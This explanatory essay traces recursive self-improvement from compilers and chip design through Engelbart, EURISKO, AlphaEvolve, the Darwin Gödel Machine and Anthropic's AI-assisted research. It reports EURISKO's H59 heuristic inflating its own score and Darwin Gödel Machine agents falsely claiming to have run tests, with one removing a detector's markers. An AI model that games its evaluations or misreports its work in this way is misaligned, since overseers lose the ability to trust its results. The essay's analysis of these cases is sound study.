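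Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that exponential growth is odd to treat as normal. After 25 doublings, a chip has over 30 million times as many transistors, so the next doubling adds vastly more than the first did. Measured by transistors added per year, a researcher in 2014 achieved over 100,000 times as much as one in 1971. Both descriptions fit an exponent of 0.8, where yearly gains keep growing in absolute terms while the percentage growth rate falls. The percentage rate is what matters for an intelligence explosion, because an exponent below 1 never produces one.

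### A compiler that compiles itself

A loop can also stop much sooner. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions for a processor. An optimising compiler also tries to make those instructions run faster, for example by doing a calculation once instead of a thousand times if the answer never changes. Because a compiler is itself a program, it can compile itself.

Suppose programmers write a compiler with better optimisations and compile it with their old one. The result, version A, can apply the new optimisations to other programs, but it was compiled without them, so it takes 100 seconds to compile its own source code. This produces version B, which has the same optimisations and was compiled with them, so it compiles the same source code in 80 seconds.

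Now B translates the code. It applies the same rules to the same text, so the result is identical to B and also takes 80 seconds. The developers of GCC, a widely used compiler, use this to test it by building it three times and checking that the second and third results match.

In Yampolskiy's version, the gains last a few passes longer. Speed can help a little if the compiler searches for optimisations against a time limit. A compiler that takes 80 seconds to do what used to take 100 can try 25% more options in the same time, and one of them may be slightly better. But it will usually have found the most valuable optimisations already.

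Version B of the compiler is faster than version A but no better at finding optimisations. Further gains require someone to invent a new kind of optimisation, and faster compiling hardly helps with that. This kind of loop improves performance but not the ability to make further improvements.

In his 2008 post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky compares the compiler to a single bond. A man who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the interest. His income rises to $100,500 and stays there. If he instead put $100,000 into bonds paying 5% and reinvested 80% of the interest, his investment would grow by 4% a year and be seven times as large after 50 years.

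The post also suggests telling the two situations apart by adding something from outside and seeing whether the rate of progress changes. Giving the man another $10,000 won't change his future income if he spends it, but will raise his income permanently if he always invests half of any extra money.

### Engineers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky applied this test to Intel. He asked what would happen to Moore's law if Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998, or if they received sealed computers from 2018 that they could use but not study. He guessed that the doubling time, which he put at 18 months, would become something like 19 months in the first case and 17 in the second. If so, computers were only slightly helping Intel make better computers.

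A former Intel engineer disagreed in the comments, saying that progress depended heavily on simulating chips and that better simulations let designers leave less margin for error. Design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex. The engineer estimated that the cycles might run hundreds of times faster with computers from ten years in the future.

But the same engineer pointed out that the manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip. Improving that process takes many physical experiments, which faster computers would not speed up much. Better computers might therefore have led to more radical designs without making transistor counts double much sooner. Yudkowsky replied that he had not known how much the work relied on physical simulation.

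Tim Tyler objected that the test changes only the machines inside Intel, which leaves out much of the feedback loop, because Intel's chips also help the people who write its software and design the other parts of its computers. The test probably does underestimate the feedback. But the rest of the world's computers were improving during the years that Bloom and colleagues studied, and research productivity still fell.

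Yudkowsky then imagined a stronger feedback loop, in which the engineers and everyone else were software copies of human minds running on the chips they produced, and robots and sensors sped up as well. Each doubling of speed would then take half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's model. If the first took 18 months, the speed would become infinite after three years.

This society passes the test easily. If someone gave it chips from six doublings in the future, it would advance 64 times as fast. If a serious obstacle then stalled progress for what felt to the engineers like ten years, only about eight weeks would pass for everyone else.

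Yudkowsky did not think this would happen, and he considered faster minds less interesting than smarter ones. He wanted to show that better chips give engineers who use computers a better tool, but would improve the engineers themselves if they ran on computers.

Hanson replied that the model was "extremely stark" and left out things that even the simplest growth models usually include. Two of these are diminishing returns and inputs, such as laboratories and factories, that don't get faster just because the researchers do. He also noted that several things can each encourage the next in a loop without making growth accelerate.

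For a rough estimate of how much each of these matters, suppose progress starts with a doubling time of two years and only a share of research inputs speeds up with the chips. Engineers then have to think four times as fast to double their research output if that share is one half, and 32 times as fast if it is one fifth. With a β of 0.2, the returns exponent is 0.8 plus the share.

| Share that speeds up with the chips | β | Returns exponent | Time until infinite speed |
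|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 2.0 | 2.9 years |
| All | 0.2 | 1.8 | 3.6 years |
| Half | 0.2 | 1.3 | 9.5 years |
| One fifth | 0.2 | 1.0 | never (steady exponential) |
| None | 0.2 | 0.8 | never (slowing) |

The first row is Yudkowsky's model with a longer doubling time, and with engineers who speed up continuously instead of at the end of each doubling. With the diminishing returns that Bloom and colleagues found, the model reaches infinity only about eight months later. Hanson's criticism is therefore stronger when it concerns the inputs that stay slow. If these make up more than four fifths of all inputs, growth is slower than exponential even though the engineers run on their own chips.

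The table's assumptions still favor an explosion, because they allow extra thinking to partly replace slow equipment. If it can't, the slowest step limits how fast progress can go. Factories also take months to make an advanced chip from a finished design, so progress can't become infinitely fast.

### AI that designs chips

AI systems run on chips and have started to do some of the work of designing them. The best-known early example is AlphaChip, which Google introduced in 2020 to place the large blocks of a chip, such as its memories. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) explains that AlphaChip divides the chip into a grid and adds one block at a time. It uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which better layouts earn higher scores.

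According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, AlphaChip takes hours to produce chip layouts that would take people weeks or months. Google used it in three successive generations of its Tensor Processing Unit, a chip designed for AI. AI therefore helped design the hardware that AI runs on, although it handled only one step of the design.

Researchers dispute how much AlphaChip helped. The critics include the chip design researchers Patrick Madden and Igor Markov. Madden told Communications of the ACM that if AlphaChip worked, Google could run the public benchmarks itself and astonish everyone. Google says its method requires training the system on earlier chips first, and that the researchers who reported poor results skipped this step and used much less computing power.

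*Nature*, which had published the original paper, investigated the complaints. Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* quotes Google's statement that the journal "found entirely in our favor". Markov replied that none of the major concerns had been resolved. He said some of the code for a comparison with an older method was still missing, and nobody could reproduce the results without Google's private data.

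Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its layouts are adequate for real chips. It is weaker evidence that they are better than those engineers would have produced with the best older software, because outsiders can't run both methods on the same Google chips.

Other researchers have found limits in this type of system. *Reinforcement Learning Policy as Macro Regulator Rather than Macro Placer* (2024) reports that these systems take a long time to train, adapt poorly to new chips and can't guarantee a good final result. It proposes using them to adjust an existing layout instead of starting with an empty chip. *A2Perf* (2025), a set of tests for AI agents, notes that designers use the systems' layouts as first drafts and refine them by hand.

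*A2Perf* also explains that measuring a layout's true quality takes slow simulations in commercial software, so the agents train on quick substitutes such as total wire length. A layout can score well on these and still turn out badly. Similarly, Maudslay thought his screw was perfect until Troughton put it under a microscope.

By autumn 2026, AI agents were working on far more than placement. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) describes competing agents from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, three large makers of chip design software. The companies mean different things by "autonomous", but all their agents depend on older tools. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reports that the new platform has seven specialised agents. OpenAI and Synopsys are also building a model that operates design software,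 according to *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (Uko, 2026).

Chips are also taking less time to design. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the industry, says that AI is cutting the usual design cycle from 18–24 months to less than a year. Its example is Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models that OpenAI and Broadcom got ready for manufacturing in about nine months. AI is probably not the only reason, because a team can also save time by reusing blocks from earlier chips or choosing a simpler design.

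*ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that a system from the company Architect Labs took an AI chip from specification to working prototype in two weeks, with no engineers involved in the design, checking or programming. Manufacturing an advanced chip takes much longer than that, so the prototype presumably ran on reprogrammable hardware.

In November 2026, a startup announced that its AI agents had designed a new processor architecture, Frostbite, from scratch. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports that, in simulations before manufacture, Frostbite delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of an in-order core, a simple kind of processor that starts instructions strictly in sequence. The ratio was 3.83 on the 15 tasks that AI had not tuned for Frostbite, so most of the gain did not come from tuning.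 However, many modern processors are more sophisticated than an in-order core, and measurements on a finished chip may differ from the simulations.

Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led the work on AlphaChip, founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025. In its launch statement, the company says it aims to complete the recursive self-improvement loop between AI and its chips (reproduced in Nenni, 2025, *Ricursive Intelligence Launches Frontier AI Lab to Transform Semiconductor Design*). *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design* (Peddie) reports that by January 2026 the company had raised $335 million at a valuation of $4 billion and had fewer than ten employees. The valuation reflects investors' hopes and is little evidence of whether the loop works.

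Faster design can't make a round shorter than the time manufacturing takes. Suppose design takes 21 months and manufacturing takes three, for a total of two years. Cutting design to nine months halves the round to one year. Cutting it to two weeks leaves about three and a half months, so chips improve about seven times as often as they did at first. Speeding up design further makes little difference unless manufacturing also gets faster.

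The gain per round may also shrink. Human engineers could count on factories to provide about twice as many transistors every two years. A designer that finishes in two weeks will use nearly the same manufacturing process for many rounds, so all its improvements will have to come from how the transistors are arranged. AI might improve manufacturing too, but that requires physical experiments and new machines.

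Even so, better chips can improve an AI designer in a way that they can't improve the engineers at Intel. They let a company run more copies of the AI, give each copy more time to think, and train a more capable successor. A human engineer who gets a faster computer can simulate more designs but is no better at thinking of them. The AI loop is therefore more like Yudkowsky's imaginary society than like the compiler.

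### Chip design's answers to the four questions

1. The output does improve the improver. Engineers can't design modern chips without earlier ones, and better chips let them simulate and check more. While people did the designing, this made their tools better but not their minds. AI designers can benefit more directly, because companies train and run them on the chips.

2. The fixed part used to be mainly the engineer's brain. As AI takes over the design, it becomes the factories, the physical experiments behind new manufacturing processes, and to some extent the older software that agents rely on to check their work.

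3. A chip traditionally took 18 to 24 months to design, plus some months to manufacture. Companies have started to finish designs in less than a year, and manufacturing now accounts for a growing share of each round.

4. Transistor counts grew at a steady exponential rate for more than 40 years, but only because research effort rose about 18-fold. With a fixed number of researchers, the returns exponent would have been about 0.8, and growth would have slowed. It is too early to tell whether AI designers will change this.

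## Two deliberate attempts: Engelbart's laboratory and EURISKO

Two research projects in California deliberately pursued the feedback that toolmakers and chip designers had treated as a bonus. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer, wanted a team to build computer tools that would help it build better ones. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist, wrote EURISKO, a program that used its rules for making discoveries to look for better rules. Both projects produced remarkable results, but neither led to runaway improvement.

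### Engelbart's plan

In the early 1960s, most people who used a computer handed over a stack of punched cards and waited for a printout. Engelbart wanted them to sit at a screen and use the machine for writing, planning and all their other mental work. *Explaining The Neglect of Doug Engelbart's Vision* (2013) quotes his 1962 report, which defined the goal as "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation" and to understand and solve it.

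His team at the Stanford Research Institute would be the first to use the tools it built. A better text editor would help the programmers write all their software, including the next text editor. Engelbart also expected people to train to use the tools. His team learned to type on a small one-handed keyboard, which left the other hand free for the mouse, a device they had invented.

In 1968 Engelbart showed the system to about 1,000 computer professionals in San Francisco. Landau and Clegg call this demonstration "the mother of all demos" in *The Engelbart Hypothesis*. The audience saw the mouse, on-screen text editing, links between documents and video conferencing all working together, decades before most offices had them.

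The laboratory did not stay ahead for long. According to Hanson's post *Friendly Teams*, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. The computer scientist Alan Kay thought the problem was that Engelbart "was trying to make a violin", and most people don't want to learn the violin. This may explain why the public waited for simpler software, but not why the tools did so little for Engelbart's own team, who had learned to use them.

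### What odds would have been fair?

During the 2008 debate, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose staff would keep using their tools to improve those same tools until the company had outgrown the rest of the world. He said Engelbart had come closer to trying this than anyone else he knew. Engelbart understood very early what computers could do, knew in detail what the tools would look like, and led a skilled team for years. Hanson asked what odds would have been reasonable for that team "taking over the world", though Engelbart never suggested that it might.

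Hanson's explanation is that a good tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that seeing a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. If so, he asked, why should anyone expect a small team of AI minds to do better?

Yudkowsky replied that the tools had helped with the wrong part of the work. If Engelbart expected cutting and pasting to make writers 20% more productive, but had overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into struggling with the typewriter, the true gain would be 2%. The hard part of writing is finding good arguments and good sentences, and that happens in the brain, which the mouse doesn't change. Yudkowsky wrote that the consequences might have been serious if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

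Most of the technology the team relied on also came from elsewhere. If a laboratory produces 1% of the progress it uses, making its staff 50% more productive speeds up that progress by only 0.5%. Yudkowsky also considered a 50% gain that leads to a further 10% and then a further 1%. Together these multiply output by about 1.67, so a team of 30 would do the work of 50. That would be a good result for a laboratory, but not enough to compete with a world with a thousand times as many people.

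Yudkowsky put the advantage of having a computer at about 10%. Hanson found it hard to believe that an office worker with modern equipment had so small an advantage over one in 1950, especially if the job was to make better computer tools. Yudkowsky granted that computers help far more than that with some problems, such as difficult integrals. He had meant the 10% as a generous guess at how much smarter they make people, and he cared only about the part of the gain that goes into making the next tools. Another commenter, a former office worker, thought computers had cut office productivity to perhaps a third of what it was in their grandparents' day, because staff now produced many approximate answers and chose between them for political reasons.

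Hanson is surely right that 10% is too low for many kinds of work, such as chip design. But whether the gain repeats matters more than its exact size. If the tools doubled the team's productivity once and later rounds added nothing, the laboratory would be like the compiler that compiles itself. Yudkowsky later commented under *Sustained Strong Recursion* that Engelbart had no strong, sustained recursion, and Hanson agreed that the tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving its tools.

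The evidence for this is thin. Nobody seems to have measured how much faster the team worked with each new version of its system, and the money ran out after only a few rounds of improvement. One reader of the debate argued that Engelbart more or less succeeded, because the internet and modern software are the tools he wanted. That is true of the world as a whole, but the improvement came at the world's pace and through the work of millions of people.

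Hanson and Yudkowsky therefore agreed that most of what the team needed was outside the laboratory, but they drew different conclusions about AI. Hanson thought a small group of AI systems would also lack those thousands of small insights. Yudkowsky thought a tool that was itself a mind could take over more and more of the outside world's intellectual work and make it part of the self-improvement loop.

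### How AM got lucky

Lenat's project began with an earlier program, AM (short for Automated Mathematician), the subject of his 1976 doctoral thesis. According to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), AM started with 115 basic ideas about sets and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, for exploring them. Combining sets led to addition, and addition led to multiplication. One heuristic was to run interesting operations backwards, which turned multiplication into the search for a number's divisors. Another was to look at extreme cases, which led AM to the primes, the numbers with only two divisors. AM later produced Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

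After about 200 discoveries, AM began to produce junk, such as the idea of a number that is both odd and even. The share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat had written the heuristics for sets, and they gave poor guidance about numbers. Adding better ones by hand helped slightly, but a program that wrote its own might keep making discoveries. It seemed easy enough to make heuristics one more subject for the program to explore.

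For years, the new heuristics were terrible. When Lenat worked out why, he also learned what had made AM successful. He explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that AM stored each mathematical idea as a short program in the language Lisp, and made new ideas by altering these programs. The program for "set of sets", for example, checks that something is a set and that each of its members is a set. If AM replaced "set" with "list", it got "list of lists", which is also a sensible idea. Many useful mathematical ideas are very short in Lisp, so a small change to one often produces another. Lenat concluded that AM's success looked rather like a fluke. As its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, the same kinds of change mostly produced nonsense.

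In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown trace AM's limit to its failure to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) adds that AM's apparent creativity came partly from how Lenat had encoded the mathematics. An observer might think the program was inventing concepts when many of them came from the language.

Heuristics did not fit Lisp as naturally. Many contained chunks of code more than a page long, and almost any change broke them. Lenat gradually split them into small labelled parts, called slots, each with one kind of job. The average chunk shrank from 60 lines to 3, and altered heuristics began to work. EURISKO could later add new types of slot itself, but Lenat took about six years to make its heuristics easy enough to change.

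### Applying a rule to a rule

In one of Lenat's examples, a heuristic called H12 had worked many times. Under another heuristic, anything with a record like that was worth generalising, so EURISKO added generalising H12 to its list of tasks. H12 began with a quick test of whether it might be relevant to a problem, which required several conditions to hold together. A third heuristic changed the AND between these conditions to OR, so that any one of them was enough.

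The new version passed the quick test much more often, but a fuller test showed that it was relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted the new version and wrote several heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One banned changing AND to OR in the conditions of a heuristic, and another banned generalising the quick test. Most of these bans were probably too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each one only some of the time and recorded the results. The ban on changing AND to OR became permanent, as did a variant of the ban on generalising the quick test.

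EURISKO's self-improvement was recursive in a literal sense, because the program's output changed how it searched for later improvements. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that its feedback loop was more closed than those of human progress or natural selection, and that it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built.

### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's most famous success was in a science-fiction war game called Traveller. In the game's national tournament, each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of up to 100 ships, and chose about 50 features for each ship, such as armour thickness. Lenat had never played, but he entered 146 concepts from the rulebooks by hand and had EURISKO simulate battles for 1,300 hours of computer time. After each battle, the program compared the two fleets and turned the differences into new design rules.

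Most players in 1981 entered fleets of about 20 large ships with enormous guns, the design Lenat had given EURISKO as a starting point. EURISKO's final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost 50 ships while destroying 19 of the enemy's 20. One opponent did some calculations and resigned before anyone fired a shot, and EURISKO's fleet won the tournament.

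Lenat acknowledged that EURISKO had mostly found loopholes in the rules, which were of little use to a real navy. For example, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 would fall to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that the first hit still left enough people to run the ship.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and, according to Johnson, announced the final version only about a week before the tournament. Lenat told Johnson that a week would not have been long enough the first time. But EURISKO had kept some general rules, including a preference for nearly extreme designs over fully extreme ones, and these helped it find another winning fleet. The organisers then said they would end the tournaments if Lenat entered and won again, so he stopped entering.

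The second win is the better evidence of self-improvement, because rules learned in one search made the next one faster. However, both searches concerned versions of the same game. Lenat also went through the results every morning, threw out heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for winning and EURISKO 40%, adding that "neither party could have won alone".

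### Why the gains ran out

EURISKO was much less successful in mathematics. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand new concepts, of which 200 were interesting and 11 were valuable new heuristics. None was a powerful new rule for set theory or number theory. Lenat thought mathematicians might already have found whatever was easy to find, or that he might have organised the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

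EURISKO could also edit its own code. It found, for example, that a fast test for whether two things are identical could sometimes replace a slower one. A few of these replacements made the program quicker, but most were useless or introduced errors. Lenat had hoped EURISKO would improve the code that controlled its overall operation, but every attempt caused bugs, because it contained too little knowledge about programming.

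Another problem was that the heuristics could affect their own scores. One new heuristic, H59, quickly reached a rating of 999 out of 1,000. Lenat eventually found that whenever EURISKO produced a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Because the heuristics had access to the whole program and could have altered any safeguard, Lenat had to put a small part of the code beyond their reach. Another heuristic directed EURISKO to delete all machine-written heuristics, and it was one of the first that EURISKO deleted.

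H59 shows why a self-improving system may need a fixed part. If a system can rewrite the standard it uses to judge improvements, its scores can rise without the system improving. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) argues that today's AI agents still face this problem of evaluating themselves reliably.

EURISKO also needed people to supply new knowledge for new subjects, as with the 146 Traveller concepts. Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox write that this need led Lenat to start Cyc, a database of millions of common-sense concepts, which he first intended as a source of general knowledge for EURISKO. He worked on Cyc for the next four decades, according to the obituary *Douglas B. Lenat*. Yudkowsky instead blamed EURISKO's lack of the kind of abstract insight that lets people skip most of a search. In his view, its changes were either blind or came from simple rules, so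 it could modify itself but had little ability to choose useful changes.

### Lenat's share

It is hard to tell how much EURISKO could have done without Lenat's morning reviews. Suppose that every ten good rules led, on average, to four more. Ten rules from Lenat would lead to four, those four to one or two, and so on, until the process stopped at about 17 rules in total. If Lenat contributed another ten each month, the program would go on adding nearly seven of its own each month. Someone who saw only the totals could easily mistake this for self-sustaining progress, but the program would stop adding rules soon after Lenat stopped contributing them.

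Few outsiders could investigate this at the time. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies to explain its successes and failures. Lenat never released EURISKO's source code and later said he had kept no copy.

Lenat died in August 2023. That November, a search for file names mentioned in his thesis turned up both programs in an archive of old Stanford files, as White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. Another programmer, seveno4, has published a version, *EURISKO*, that runs on a revived Lisp system. A programmer who read the code found EURISKO's much easier to follow than AM's because of its named slots, which fits Lenat's account of why they mattered. The recovered code shows that EURISKO existed and that it runs. To find out what Lenat contributed, someone would have to repeat the Traveller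 runs without anyone removing the bad rules.

EURISKO is a clear counterexample to the idea that a program will take off once it can change the rules by which it improves. In terms of Yudkowsky's "flatline or blow up", it flatlined. But it is much weaker evidence about a loop with a more capable improver. The most capable component was the human brain in Engelbart's laboratory and Lenat himself in Lenat's, and neither loop could improve that component. Today's agents that edit their own code are a better test because they start with far more knowledge of programming than EURISKO had.

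However, people who expect an explosion can use this defence after any failure by saying that some essential component was outside the loop. The explanation is more convincing if they name the component in advance.

### The two projects' answers to the four questions

1. The output did improve the improver in both cases. Engelbart's tools helped his team write software, probably by a modest amount. EURISKO's new heuristics joined the set that produced later ones, and rules from 1981 helped it win in 1982.

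2. In Engelbart's laboratory the fixed part was the brain, although training could change how people used it. In EURISKO it was Lenat's judgement, the small protected section of code and, in practice, the control code, since every attempt to change it caused bugs.

3. Engelbart's team had to write each new tool and learn to use it, which took people months or years. EURISKO's simulated battles took between 2 and 30 minutes, and Lenat reviewed the results about every 12 hours. Its rounds were therefore very short by the standards of evolution, culture or chip design, but this did not help once they stopped producing good rules.

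4. Engelbart's project went from a written plan to a system decades ahead of its time in six years, but it ended too soon for anyone to estimate a returns exponent. AM's success rate collapsed as it moved away from the subject Lenat had prepared it for. EURISKO got further, but it kept needing new concepts and corrections from Lenat, and its progress faded.

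## AI systems used to build AI, 2025 and 2026

Recursive self-improvement has already started by Good's earlier and weaker condition, which requires only a machine good enough to help people design a better one. Nobody can say exactly when it started, although the title of his 1965 paper, which refers to "the First Ultraintelligent Machine", suggests a definite starting point. EURISKO failed to improve its own control code because it contained so little knowledge about programming. Modern language models contain a great deal, and companies now use them to improve the programs, data and experiments that go into the next models. These systems differ mainly in how much they can change the system that does the improving.

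### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. A person gives it a program, marks the parts it may change, and supplies a second program that scores the results. Gemini, Google's family of language models, proposes changes to the marked code. AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version, then stores the good ones in a database as examples for Gemini to improve on. This resembles natural selection, except that the variants come from a model trained on a large amount of code instead of from random mutation.

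Training Gemini takes an enormous number of matrix multiplications. Many are too large for a chip to do at once, so software splits them into tiles, and the best split depends on the shape of the matrices and the details of the chip. AlphaEvolve found a splitting rule that made this code 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. This kind of tuning used to take engineers months, and AlphaEvolve did it in days. It also found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. Genewein and colleagues mention its improvements to production chip circuits as well.

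AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it sped up the training of the models it depends on. It made one piece of code 23% faster, which reduced the time that code takes by about 19% and Gemini's total training time by 1%. The code therefore accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time, and eliminating its running time entirely would have saved about 5%. Even if AlphaEvolve could cut training time by another 1% every round, it would need 69 rounds to halve it, and Google DeepMind says each round takes months.

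AlphaEvolve doesn't edit Gemini's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how Gemini behaves. It works only on problems that a program can score, and it can't choose its own problem or question the scoring program.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are hardly ever possible for real software. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues presented in May 2025, tests each change instead.

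The Darwin Gödel Machine improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that instructs it and lets it read files, edit them and run commands. The experiment started with one simple agent. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, and a language model reads the record of a task that agent failed and suggests a change. The agent then makes the change to its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it goes into the archive even if it scores worse than its parent, because a poor version sometimes leads to a good one later.

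After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of tasks from SWE-bench, up from 20%. SWE-bench gives an agent a bug report from a real software project and checks whether its fix passes the project's tests. On another set of programming tasks, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful changes were the kind a programmer might make. For example, agents began to edit specific lines instead of rewriting whole files, and to make several attempts and pick the best.

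Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent did all the rewriting, so improved agents could not help make later changes. It reached 39%. On these figures, 19 of the 30 points gained needed no recursion, and the other 11 may have come from agents getting better at improving themselves. A run cost about $22,000 and took about two weeks, so few repeats were possible and luck could explain part of the difference. If computing costs fall fourfold each year, a rate Genewein and colleagues treat as conservative, the same run would cost about $340 three years later.

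The Darwin Gödel Machine used the same language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, throughout, along with the same tests and the same rule for picking agents. The agent could therefore make better use of the model's abilities but could not add to them. Later models solved nearly all of SWE-bench. Some of that progress came from better agent code, but much of it came from improvements to the language model, which the Darwin Gödel Machine could not change.

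Some agents also falsely reported that they had run tests, so the researchers asked the system to fix this and scored its attempts with a detector. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the detector relied on, much as EURISKO's rule H59 had inflated its own rating.

### Inside Anthropic

Companies that train large models can change much more than either of these systems can. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

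In a March 2026 poll, 130 research staff estimated how much more they produced with Claude than they would have without any AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, criticised a survey in an earlier Anthropic report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and said its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

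Claude does best when somebody else has set the goal. Anthropic regularly gives new models code that trains a small AI system and asks them to make it run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Claude couldn't necessarily speed up Anthropic's real training by as much. Engineers have already spent years tuning the code for real training runs, which is presumably why AlphaEvolve saved Google only 1% of its training time.

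Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open research problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak model alone, and 100% meant doing as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97%. They worked a combined 800 hours, roughly ten times as long as the two people, and cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

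People still choose which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. To test whether Claude could make such decisions, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher was about to make a poor choice, and asked several models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. It preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 to the researcher's choice in 51% of cases, and the suggestion from Mythos Preview in 64%. Anthropic acknowledges that the test favours the models, because it includes only cases where the person chose poorly. The rise is therefore more informative than either figure, although with 129 cases each could be off by about eight points.

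Anthropic argues that this remaining human role may not hold AI back much, because most progress comes from trying something, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Genewein and colleagues likewise attribute most gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes. Anthropic also claims that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, but this doesn't follow. If choosing directions was 5% of the original work and people can't do it any faster, research can become at most 20 times as fast. The acceleration can compound only if the human part also shrinks or each hour of it achieves more and more.

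### Has progress sped up?

Outsiders have studied these questions closely only once, when METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen people and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the findings, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

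METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate relies partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. On that index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but the figure falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that without this extra help from AI, the pace would have risen by about 20% instead of doubling. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by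 itself.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that AI coding help may have played a smaller part in Anthropic's recent speedup than people think. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that the best scores on its capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. That was roughly when reasoning models arrived, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. According to nostalgebraist, the 2024 speedup came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed a similar one only in late 2025, so Anthropic may have had the same benefit from reasoning training later.

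This fits the public data well. METR's judgement rests partly on private data, so outsiders can't rule it out. More time should help distinguish the two explanations, because a new training method would raise the pace once, while growing help from AI should keep raising it.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers what METR's findings imply if they are right. He separates the loop into three links: a better model supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces a better model. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. He has raised his estimates of the other two only slightly, because experiments also need computing power, which extra labour may not replace.

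If research output depends equally on labour and computing power, and so rises with the square root of labour, four times the labour would double the pace of progress. That matches both the staff poll and METR's estimate, but the match is weak evidence, because the fourfold figure is a guess and the two estimates are from different months. The calculation does show how staff could be producing far more, as they say, while the models improve only twice as fast.

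Anthropic has set written thresholds for automated research, but even people with unusual access could say only months later that these had plausibly or probably been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has probably also passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

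### OpenAI's loss figures

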